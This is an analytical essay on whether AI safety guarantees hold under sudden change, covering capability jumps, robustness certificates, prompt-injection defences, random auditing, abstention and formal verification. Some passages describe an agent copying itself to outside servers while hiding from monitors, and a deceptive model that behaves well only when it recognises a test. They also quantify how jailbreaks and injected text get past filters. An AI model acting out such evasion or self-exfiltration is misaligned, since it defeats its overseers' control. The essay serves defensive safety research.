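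No capability measure shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. A sevenfold acceleration of the ECI from February 2026 would have raised the highest score by about 33 points by early June. It rose by about 6, from 156.2 to 162.5, which is close to the old trend. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers published in December. Besides differing in loss, models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes, and the contribution of each factor to the capability of OpenAI's models has varied over time. If this is right, the steady capability trend is the sum of two uneven ones, so its past steadiness is no reason to expect either part to stay steady. The explanation is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviews less strictly than its reports.

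METR's time horizons are the other widely used trend. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The latest version of the test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated by early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A further jump in capability could go undetected when models already score near the top of a test.

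ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a threshold, this error is more troubling than the error in the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, a model could cross a threshold about five months before or after the chart indicates, even if the doubling time is exactly right. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

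Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos found that the model had jumped about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. In one release, a schedule that relied on the trend would have lost about seven months of margin for exploiting flaws and perhaps none for finding them. A single margin for all cyber abilities would therefore have been too small for exploiting flaws, though possibly adequate for finding them.

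### How often technology jumps

Frameworks should allow for jumps in capability, though history suggests that very large ones are rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review written when AlphaZero was new, measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and AI Impacts had verified around five. It found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it called the question open. On that scale, the 5-point jump of the first reasoning models equals a little under a year of progress, and the Mythos jump about seven months.

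These numbers are reassuring if the worry is a decade of progress overnight, but less so for a safety team, whose margins may be only months wide. AI Impacts was asking whether some company might suddenly gain a decisive advantage. A jump far too small to give a company that advantage can still take a model past both an alarm threshold and a danger level between two tests.

AI Impacts' base rate also leaves out measures that start from zero, because the first example of anything is an infinite improvement on none. Many safety tests start from zero. For example, models may fail every attempt to evade a monitor until one succeeds. AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would normally show up as a jump in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is plausible for abilities with a market, but it is harder to say which existing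 measure would have jumped when a model first deceived its overseers.

People who worry about sudden change often focus on a few decisive abilities. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that AI doesn't have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, because it "just needs to surpass enough of them". Suppose an AI agent could copy itself to outside computers only if it could find a vulnerable server, break in, pay for more computing power and hide from monitors. If it acquired these skills one at a time, the last in September, a general index might show steady progress all year, but the agent couldn't copy itself until September. A single advance in training could also bring several missing skills at once, as reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have done in mathematics and programming. Pachocki expects capability jumps in the next few years to be at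 least as large as those so far, and writes that OpenAI's large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

AI Impacts considers a similar argument about replacing human workers, who also need many skills at once. It answers that new technology usually complements people before it replaces them. People can supply the skills the machine lacks, so the effects begin earlier and grow more gradually. In the example, an agent that can't yet pay for its own computers is already dangerous if a human accomplice pays for them. This weakens the case that the danger will arrive suddenly, but it also means the danger arrives earlier, and a developer who tests only what the agent can do alone would miss it.

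Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Broad capability indexes have risen fairly smoothly, with one visible jump and change of slope in 2024. The specific abilities that cause particular harms have improved less smoothly. A safety framework can therefore fail when one of these abilities jumps, even if jumps in the broad indexes are rare.

### Fast change without a jump

On either side's view, the safeguards could fail without a true discontinuity. AI Impacts concedes that in a feedback loop where AI improves AI, each step would be only a little faster than the last, but growth that became fast enough "would be much like a discontinuity from our perspective". It doubted that such a loop would get far, since positive feedback is common and rarely comes to dominate. Pachocki now strongly expects, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the present speed of progress could be sustained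 into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development.

If OpenAI's rate after the break, 0.156 a year, doubled every six months, the margin of 0.03 would last ten weeks at first and about seventeen days a year later, with no jump along the way. Weekly tests would then still leave ten days to respond, so the response time would become the constraint. Ten days may be long enough to restrict access to a model, but installing stronger security or learning to monitor a new kind of reasoning takes longer.

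A developer can shorten τ by preparing the response in advance. It can also reduce r. In late November 2026, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing internal model before using it for AI research. This would set a minimum time between steps, however large they are. But a company that waits alone slows only its own models.

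## When an adversary chooses the inputs

A jump in capability can use up a safety margin by accident, but an attacker searches for the point where the margin is thinnest. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats deliberately manipulated prompts separately from inputs that are merely unexpected. A guarantee about average behaviour may be adequate for unexpected inputs, but it does not protect against an attacker who looks for the worst one.

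Suppose users can word a request in 10,000 equally natural ways, and a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one of them. Someone who picks a wording at random gets the harmful answer 0.01% of the time, while an attacker who can try them all gets it every time. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found that rewordings with the same meaning can shift the outputs of a network's modules in a systematic direction, and that a short round of fine-tuning can correct this bias. Their certificate covers random changes to a prompt. In the example above, such a certificate could hold with 99.99% probability and still not hinder the attacker.

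### One hostile request in a thousand

Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on ordinary traffic P so that it misjudges at most 1% of requests. After release, one request in a thousand comes from an attacker. The new traffic is

Q = 0.999 · P + 0.001 · A,

where A is the distribution of hostile requests. For any event, the probabilities under P and Q differ by at most 0.001, so the total variation distance is at most 0.001. The filter's error rate is then at most 1.1%, and its coverage is at least 98.9% instead of 99%.

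The filter can satisfy this bound and still miss every attack. A million requests include 1,000 hostile ones, and all of them could be among the roughly 11,000 errors that the bound allows. Marginal coverage always allows failure on a small group, but attackers can place all of their requests in that group. For hostile requests alone, the relevant distance is between P and A, and if it is 1, as it can be, the bound guarantees nothing.

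Watching the overall error rate helps little. By the earlier formula for detection delay, even an ideal monitor needs about 94,000 reviews to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%. If a reviewer sees one request in a hundred, about 9,400 attacks have succeeded by then. Regret bounds hold even when an adversary chooses the sequence, but they limit the learner's total loss, not its loss on the attacked cases.

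*Beyond Aggregate Risk*, the July 2026 study of AI agents that call software tools, reports that one controller kept its overall violation rate at 2.9%, within a 10% budget averaged over all the fields in a tool call. The same controller let through 100% of the attacked fields that set an action's target, such as the recipient of a message.

The study also gives the general relation V = π · V_att, where π is the share of fields under attack, V_att is the share of attacked fields that get through with a hostile value, and V is the resulting rate over all fields. At π = 0.001, V can't exceed 0.1%, so even a controller that stops no attacks meets a 1% budget. A developer can calibrate on attacked fields only, which limits V_att however rare attacks are. But this works only if future attacks are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and attackers have a strong incentive to change their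 methods.

### Margin divided by slope

To withstand a search for the worst input, a guarantee has to cover every input in a stated set. A known Lipschitz constant provides such a certificate, just as it gave the gate for new model weights its radius. Here the margin m(x) is the score of the classifier's chosen answer minus the score of the runner-up. If m has Lipschitz constant L, no change to the input smaller than

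m(x) / L

can alter the answer. The attacker may know everything about the classifier and search inside that radius forever.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this radius is exact for a linear classifier. For neural networks, they say that bounds on the global constant are very loose when the network is expressive, and that the exact local constant is intractable to compute.

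The bounds are even worse for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Newhouse and colleagues note that standard self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so they had to modify it to get a bound. Even with this change, the bound for their most accurate transformer is 10²⁶⁴, so a margin of 1 gives a radius of only 10⁻²⁶⁴.

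The researchers had more success with small image classifiers. Two networks were both about 45% accurate, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,619. For the same margin, the first network's certified radius is about 500 times larger. When the researchers attacked both networks on 2,000 test images, the first also kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger.

### Averaging over noise

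Randomized smoothing obtains a known constant from a classifier that has none. The defender adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If f gives the top answer with probability p > 1/2 under this noise, no change to the input shorter than

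R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is therefore 1.16. Distance here is straight-line distance over pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 100 pixels by a tenth of their range.

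To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that would be easiest to fool, given only that it returns the top answer with probability p. Its boundary turns out to be a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change δ. Moving the input by δ moves the whole noise cloud towards that plane, and the probability of the top answer falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to, at worst, 91%. The worst case is 63% for a change of length 1 and 50% for a change of length 1.16.

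The original classifier f doesn't have to be smooth. Cohen and colleagues write that their theorem "assumes nothing about f", so f may jump anywhere. Two nearby inputs have heavily overlapping noise clouds, so f receives almost the same mixture of noisy copies for both. For any f, Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ as a function of the input. In the example the constant is 2, and dividing the margin of 2.33 by 2 gives 1.16 again. The defender knows L because the noise level determines it. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the defender has to deploy that one and run f repeatedly for each prediction.

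Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, but sampling gives a lower bound. If 300 noisy copies all produce the same answer, then by the rule of three p is at least 99% with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.16. The samples are independent because the defender generates the noise. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the radius, and even three million matching answers only raise it to 2.38.

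More noise also extends the radius, but it makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
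|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

No proof can extend the radius R using the same information. Cohen and colleagues show that for every input change longer than R, some classifier fits the measured probabilities but gives a different answer after the change.

### Outside the certified set

The certificate covers only changes shorter than R. Moving a handwritten digit made of 100 white pixels to an empty part of the image changes 200 pixels completely. The distance is √200, or about 14, twelve times the radius in the example, although a person still reads the same digit. Moved digits were also the ones that consistently misled the network in Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests.

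A certificate also shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same within a radius, so the classifier makes an error if the correct answer changes there. In text, one edit can change the correct answer. "The tumour is not malignant" and "the tumour is malignant" differ by one word, so a classifier with a certified radius of one word gives both the same label and must be wrong about one of them.

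*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of inserted, deleted or substituted tokens. Adding a small amount of noise to a word makes no sense, so the method deletes tokens at random and takes the majority answer over many shortened copies. Suppose each token is deleted with probability q and an attacker substitutes r tokens. With probability q^r, all the substituted tokens are deleted, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original. The probability of the top answer therefore falls by at most 1 − q^r.

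If the top answer starts at 99% and there are two classes, it keeps its majority as long as q^r > 0.51, where q is the deletion rate and r is the number of substituted words. At q = 0.9, the guarantee covers up to six substitutions but leaves the classifier about 20 words of a 200-word review. At q = 0.5, it covers none. Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain understandable, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length. This increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

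Huang and colleagues also report that the typical certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. Four or five extra edits can account for the whole increase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token text has ten million variants with a single substitution, and each further edit multiplies the number by about a million or more. The researchers acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

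*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against changes such as swapped synonyms, and filters the randomly altered copies by meaning before using them. Earlier certificates had loose bounds because they skipped this step, and they needed a great deal of repeated sampling. CluCERT produces tighter bounds with less sampling.

### Certificates for chatbots

A chatbot writes free text, so its developer cares more about whether an answer is harmful than whether it stays the same. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its hostile part have changed.

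Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with seven billion parameters each and found that attacks weaken gradually instead. In one of their fitted curves, the success rate after k changes is

0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043.

After ten changes, 9.7% of attacks still work, and on this curve the rate never falls below 4.3%. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimates ε from data. In one example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them hostile, and the defence changes a tenth of the 240. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, the attack fails on a single altered copy at least 93% of the time. By the paper's formula, a vote among ten copies defeats it more than 99.99% of the time.

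The gain from voting depends on whether the 5% applies to each attack or is only an average. The certificate requires each attack to fail on 95% of altered copies, but the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. If 5% of attacks survived every alteration and the rest survived none, the average would still be 5%, and voting would stop 95% of attacks however many copies the defender made. Attackers would then keep using the ones that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes, and they warn that the fitted decay may not hold for other models and attacks.

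Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid measuring distance between prompts. Their certificate is for chatbots with a narrow purpose, and it holds for every possible prompt. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, estimates how likely an answer y is without seeing the prompt. The main model's answer goes out only if the main model finds it at most 2^k times as likely per token as the guide does. With up to T attempts, the probability that the system ever gives an answer of N tokens is then at most

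2^(kN) · T · G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer. The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so the attacker can't influence it.

For a 20-token answer with k = 3 and one attempt, the bound is about 10⁻²² if the answer is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1%. If the answer is on-topic and the guide gives each token 20%, the bound is above 1 and so restricts nothing.

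However, the system also rejects good answers. With Llama-3-8B as the main model, the score on a medical question benchmark was 73.4% without a certificate. It fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic answer in a test set, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

Those limits apply to each exact wording of an answer. If someone can word a forbidden instruction in ten billion ways, a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on each wording allows a total probability of 1. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the limits over all forbidden answers is intractable. The guide also doesn't take the question into account. A tax chatbot may correctly reply "Once a year" to a question about filing a return, so it could give the same reply to someone who asks how often to shower. And because the guide often fails to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, the method probably can't make a chatbot's answers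 safe, though it can keep them on topic.

### Larger prediction sets

Conformal prediction can withstand bounded attacks if the developer enlarges its prediction sets. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports tests on small photographs in which calibration used clean images and coverage fell when an attacker altered the test images. Sets based on noisy images were more resilient, but they also lost coverage unless the researchers enlarged them.

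*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes the basic method, which Gendler and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer averages each answer's score over noise and applies Φ⁻¹ to the result, which gives the new score a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. An attack of length at most ε can then raise the correct answer's score by at most ε/σ. Adding ε/σ to the threshold therefore keeps the correct answer in the set whenever it would have been there for the clean image.

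Suppose an image classifier gives four diagnoses average probabilities of 50%, 32%, 14% and 4%, and calibration sets the threshold at an average score of 0.70, as in the earlier clinic example. With σ = 0.5, the set grows as follows.

| Largest attack, ε | Lowest probability that stays in the set | Diagnoses in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 3 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 4 |

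At ε = 1, the set contains every possible answer. Since a theorem fixes the coverage, average set size is the natural way to compare such methods, and *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses it to measure efficiency. Smoothing also takes computation. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) used 1,024 noisy copies to estimate smoothed scores, four times as many as earlier work. Even so, one smoothing method still returned sets with every possible answer on some splits of the data. The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one noisy copy.

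These methods still require exchangeability. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that adding Gaussian noise preserves it, but the images must be exchangeable before the attacker alters them. If a hospital also buys a new scanner, the larger threshold covers the attack but not the change of scanner.

### Tool calls under attack

For an agent that reads web pages and emails, nobody can state a maximum distance between a harmless page and a hostile one. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore relies on calibration alone. The researchers recorded six language models on two benchmarks in which hostile text is meant to redirect an agent's actions. They scored how strongly untrusted text seemed to influence each field of a tool call, and used conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each type of field.

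In the hardest test, the attacker used attack families absent from the calibration data and chose the least detectable of several successful attacks. The budget allowed violations in 2% of target fields. A single fixed threshold, modelled on an existing defence, let through 3.6% to 6.5%, while the separate thresholds let through 0.0%.

No theorem guarantees that 0.0%. The researchers claim a certificate only when calibration and test fields are exchangeable, or after recalibration on labelled cases from the new conditions. Otherwise, the violation rate is guaranteed only to stay below the budget plus the total variation distance between the old and new fields. When they added noise to the detector, fixed thresholds for each type of field exceeded the 2% budget only at a distance of about 0.41, where the theorem allows a violation rate of up to 43%. Random noise causes far fewer violations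 than the theorem allows, but an attacker would try to cause as many as possible.

The conformal step may not explain the good result either. In separate tests with new models and attacks, fixed thresholds for each type of field stayed within budget in every run, as the conformal thresholds did. Treating the field types separately seems to have mattered most. The study also limited the simulated attacker by excluding attacks that optimise a prompt using the model's gradients.

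Changing the attack in a way that disabled the detector did much more damage. The detector relied heavily on finding the attacker's exact words in a field. Without them, one version did worse than guessing, and a threshold fixed beforehand let through 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibration brought the average down to 0.04%, but the controller then blocked or changed 84% of the harmless fields, because a valid threshold for an uninformative detector has to stop almost everything.

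Even when the detector worked, the defence made the agents less useful. Across the six models, separate thresholds cut the attack success rate from 39.7% to 0.0%. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 25.2% when the controller restored suspicious fields to trusted values, and to 9.9% when it rejected the whole call. These figures come from replayed recordings, so a live agent might have found another way to finish some tasks.

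The certificate covers only field values. An attacker who can't change the account number on a payment might still get the agent to choose a different tool, leave out a step or change the order of its actions. The certificate also stops holding each time attackers change their methods. Recalibrating then takes time, because with a 2% budget the developer needs at least 49 labelled fields of the relevant type before any threshold qualifies.

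## Guarantees that hold without gradual change, and what they cost

Attackers who change their methods can undo a calibrated defence. Sudden change also weakens the other guarantees, but most of them still hold in part.

| Guarantee | Smoothness premise | What breaks it | What remains without it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage | New cases come from nearly the same source as old ones | New users, prompts or model settings | Coverage minus the size of the shift | Possibly no coverage at all |
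| Coverage averaged over time | Slow or rare change, for good coverage at most moments | A jump | The correct long-run average | Runs of misses, and a true answer after every prediction |
| Monitoring | Harm moves the monitored score noticeably | Small or hidden increases in harm | A limit on false alarms | No limit on detection delay |
| Regret bounds | The best policy rarely changes | Frequent changes | Low regret against the best fixed policy | That policy may do badly |
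| Asking a mentor | Safe actions carry over to similar situations | Similar situations that need opposite actions | The mentor's own safety, if the agent always asks | The mentor's time |
| New settings and weights | A known Lipschitz constant | A steep direction that nobody tested | Results for the settings and versions already tested | A test for every change |
| Rare-failure forecasts | Near misses lead up to failures | A trigger missing from the tests | The rule of three | A bound too loose for catastrophes |
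| Capability forecasts | Abilities follow a smooth curve | A jump or a faster trend | Tests of the finished model | No warning before training |
| Robustness certificates | A known Lipschitz constant | A network whose constant is huge or unknown | A certificate from averaging over added noise | Lower accuracy and many runs per input |

The last row shows that operators don't have to accept what remains. Randomized smoothing works for any classifier because the defender supplies the noise. Operators can similarly add their own randomness to output checks, set their own limits on harm, or prove that certain harms can't happen.

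### Random auditing

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs in a day, 100 of them bad, and auditors read 300 chosen uniformly at random. The chance that they miss every bad one is

(9,900/10,000) · (9,899/9,999) · … · (9,601/9,701) ≈ 4.7%.

Only the number of bad outputs matters, so they may all come in the last minute of the day or follow a pattern that an attacker chose. If the auditors instead read the first 300 outputs, they would miss any fault that began at noon. A fixed rule such as reading every 33rd output spreads the checks out, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid them.

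The auditors have to draw the sample from a complete log, after the system has produced the outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a deceptive system may recognise a pre-release test environment and behave well only there. Auditing real outputs removes this weakness because there is no separate environment to recognise. The reviewers still have to recognise bad outputs, though. If they overlook half of the ones they read, the chance of missing all 100 bad outputs rises to about 22%.

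The table gives the chance of catching at least one bad output.

| Bad outputs among 10,000 | 300 read | 3,000 read | 9,500 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a single bad output among 10,000 is enough to cause a disaster, auditors who review 300 outputs at random will catch it only 3% of the time. No other way of choosing 300 outputs does better in the worst case, because the 10,000 chances of selection add up to 300, so at least one output has a chance of 3% or less. Auditors can do better only if they make a further assumption about which outputs are likely to be bad.

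For harms that repeat, a continuing audit limits how many go unnoticed. If auditors read each output with an independent probability of 3%, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 99 bad outputs, whether these arrive within an hour or over ten years. But up to 98 others may already have caused harm. A clean audit also covers only the outputs in the log, so applying its result to future outputs again requires assuming that they will resemble past ones.

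### Declining to act

A system can prevent some harm by passing uncertain cases to a person. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recommends this for engineering, because a valid prediction interval can become too wide to guide a decision.

Kotte calculated how many cases an unreliable system has to decline. Let μ be its base risk, meaning its average loss if it answers everything. Let α be the highest average loss allowed on the cases it answers, and M the largest possible loss on one case. If μ is greater than α, any distribution-free method must decline at least

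(μ − α)/(M − α)

of the cases. With μ = 0.25, α = 0.10 and M = 1, that is 17%.

To prove this, suppose the system answers a share p of the cases. These contribute at most αp to the average loss, and the declined ones would have contributed at most M(1 − p). The two parts add up to μ, so μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), and solving for 1 − p gives the formula. For example, suppose 25 of 100 answers would be wrong. If the system declines 17 cases and all of them are errors, 8 errors remain among 83 answers, or 9.6%. If it declines only 16, at least 9 errors remain among 84, or 10.7%. The proof doesn't depend on how the system chooses which cases to decline, so a better algorithm can't decline fewer than the minimum.

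A real system has to decline more cases than the minimum because it can't identify its errors perfectly. If its confidence score is unrelated to its errors, the error rate among the answers stays at 25% however many cases it declines, so it has to decline them all. The minimum also rises when the maximum loss M is lower, because each declined case removes less harm. At M = 0.5, with the same μ and α, the system has to decline at least 37.5% of cases.

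More capable models can meet the same risk target while declining fewer cases. On a task of finding the names of people and places in news articles, Kotte measured a base risk of 0.42 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.24 for one with 72 billion. To meet a 10% target, the smaller model has to decline at least 36% of cases and the larger one at least 16%. On questions that people had typed into Google, even the larger model had to decline at least 67%.

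In Kotte's transfers to a new dataset, described earlier, a fixed threshold missed the 10% target 14 out of 16 times. The tests went from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and from trivia questions to Google queries. The base risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%. Adaptive conformal inference also missed the target 14 out of 16 times at each of the seven step sizes. In the few runs that met the target, the system answered almost nothing.

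The adaptive method fails here partly because its update counts a declined case as a loss of zero. If a system answers a fifth of its cases and gets half of those wrong, its average loss over all cases is 10%. That meets a 10% target, so the updates don't move the threshold on average, even though the people who receive answers face a 50% error rate.

Kotte's anytime-valid monitor, like Conformal Selective Acting, releases answers only at confidence levels that have passed a statistical test. It never missed the target in the 16 tests, but it declined an average of 100% of cases, rounded to the nearest percentage point. A perfect selector would have had to decline only between 33% and 83%. The monitor was useful on easier data, such as a data-extraction task where it let a model answer 65% of cases at the 10% target without an error.

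The monitor also needs someone to label the cases it declines. Kotte argues that without these labels, no method that ever answers can keep the error rate within a limit at every moment, because an adversary can make the first released answer wrong. But the same adversary also defeats a system that has every past label, because that system must still release an answer before learning whether it is right. The monitor's theorem avoids the problem by instead bounding the average risk over all past cases above a confidence level, including those the monitor declined. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a jump that begins with the next answer.

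Declining is more complicated for agents, which act in several steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying agents' plans, highlights an experiment in which blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably help the agent complete the task safely. For instance, an agent that has cancelled a customer's flight may do more harm if a safety check then stops it from booking the replacement.

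### Limiting the damage of a jump

Developers can also limit the damage from sudden changes by capping what a system can do. If software outside the model blocks any payment above $500 and limits total payments to $5,000 a day, an AI agent can't pay out more than $5,000 in a day, however abruptly its behaviour changes. Without the daily limit, it could split a large payment into many small ones.

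Caps also make other guarantees more useful. In the earlier example of exponential weights, the learner's total loss over 10,000 decisions could exceed the best expert's by up to 107 times the worst possible loss on one decision. Capping the loss on each decision at $500 limits that excess to $53,500, which a company can budget for. But the agent then can't pay a customer who is owed $600. Caps are also hard to define for harms without a natural size, such as a leaked password.

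Other industries have long relied on limits that work whatever goes wrong. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites a reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, and relief valves, which open at a set pressure regardless of the cause.

Staged release limits how many people encounter a new fault before someone notices it. In the earlier chatbot example, a jump in the harm rate from 1% to 5% caused about 450 extra harmful replies before the alarm. If the developer first gives the new version to 1% of users, and the reviewer reads all of their conversations, the alarm takes as long, but only four or five extra harmful replies occur. The other users must wait for the new version. A small first stage also won't reveal faults that appear only at a later date or only when many copies of the system interact.

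Testing more often during scaling limits how much compute a developer can add between tests. If a developer tests after every doubling of training compute, the first model found to have a dangerous ability will have at most twice the compute of the last one found without it. With tenfold steps, it could have ten times as much. Testing after every doubling takes about 3.3 times as many rounds as testing after every tenfold increase. Smaller steps don't limit how much ability can jump between tests unless someone knows the Lipschitz constant, which is needed to turn a bound on compute into a bound on ability.

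If developers run fresh tests on every version, they don't have to assume that a new model behaves like the old one. These tests limit each version's average failure rate on inputs like those in the tests. As before, 300 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. But if ten successive versions all fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes its 300 tests. To keep this chance below 5%, the developer needs about 530 tests per version. The developer should also use new prompts each time, because a model trained to fix its failures on the old prompts may still fail on similar ones.

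### Proof relative to a model of the world

A proof can cover every case without assuming that neighbouring cases behave alike. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build what they call guaranteed safe AI on such proofs. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For a power grid, the world model might consist of equations for generators and lines, and the specification might require every line to stay within its rated load. The verifier would have to show that no command the AI can issue would overload a line.

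Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model may be a black-box simulator learned from data, a causal model that experts have audited, or a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues don't count systems that rely on the least rigorous versions as guaranteed safe. The verifier's result may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

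The most common objection is that the proof applies only to a model of the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson argues this in more detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

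Even a proof that doesn't assume smoothness in the model may need it to apply to the real world. Suppose a verifier has proved that a warehouse robot always stays at least 10 cm from people in the model, but the model's prediction of the robot's position is off by up to 1 mm per step. If the errors simply add up, the proof guarantees that the robot won't touch anyone for 100 steps. If each step also magnifies the existing error by 10%, the guarantee lasts only 25 steps. This magnification factor, 1.1, is a Lipschitz constant. No finite constant exists at the edge of a loading ramp, because an arbitrarily small difference in position can determine whether the robot falls.

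Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000, and the evidence for such a small ε has to come from outside the proof.

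### Replies to the objection

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, replies that a model can be correct without being exact. It can state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees instead of predicting 43, and the proof then has to hold for every value below 50. This is called sound over-approximation. A warehouse model could likewise let each worker move in any direction at any moment, at up to 3 metres per second, so that the proof would cover sudden turns. But a speed limit is a Lipschitz condition, with time as the input and position as the output, so the model still assumes smoothness. What we know about human bodies supports that assumption much better than a few tests without failures could.

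This caution makes the system less useful. If the robot takes a second to stop, it has to start braking whenever a worker is within 3 metres, even if the worker is walking away. In the essay's biology example, a verifier approves a virus as harmless only if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. That rule would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

A second defence is to monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup when observations depart from the model's predictions. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that, for the next two steps, the main controller will keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover it. This handles a sudden change if there is time to recover, as there may be when a drone drifts off course, but not when an agent has just published a password.

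The system can also run for a limited period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is 99% for ten steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. But if the developer approves a hundred ten-step periods in a row using the same model, the guarantee for the whole run is 37%. Shorter periods help only if each new approval uses fresh evidence about the world.

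Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take, not just the one path a plan needs to succeed. Their better point is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that others can check them.

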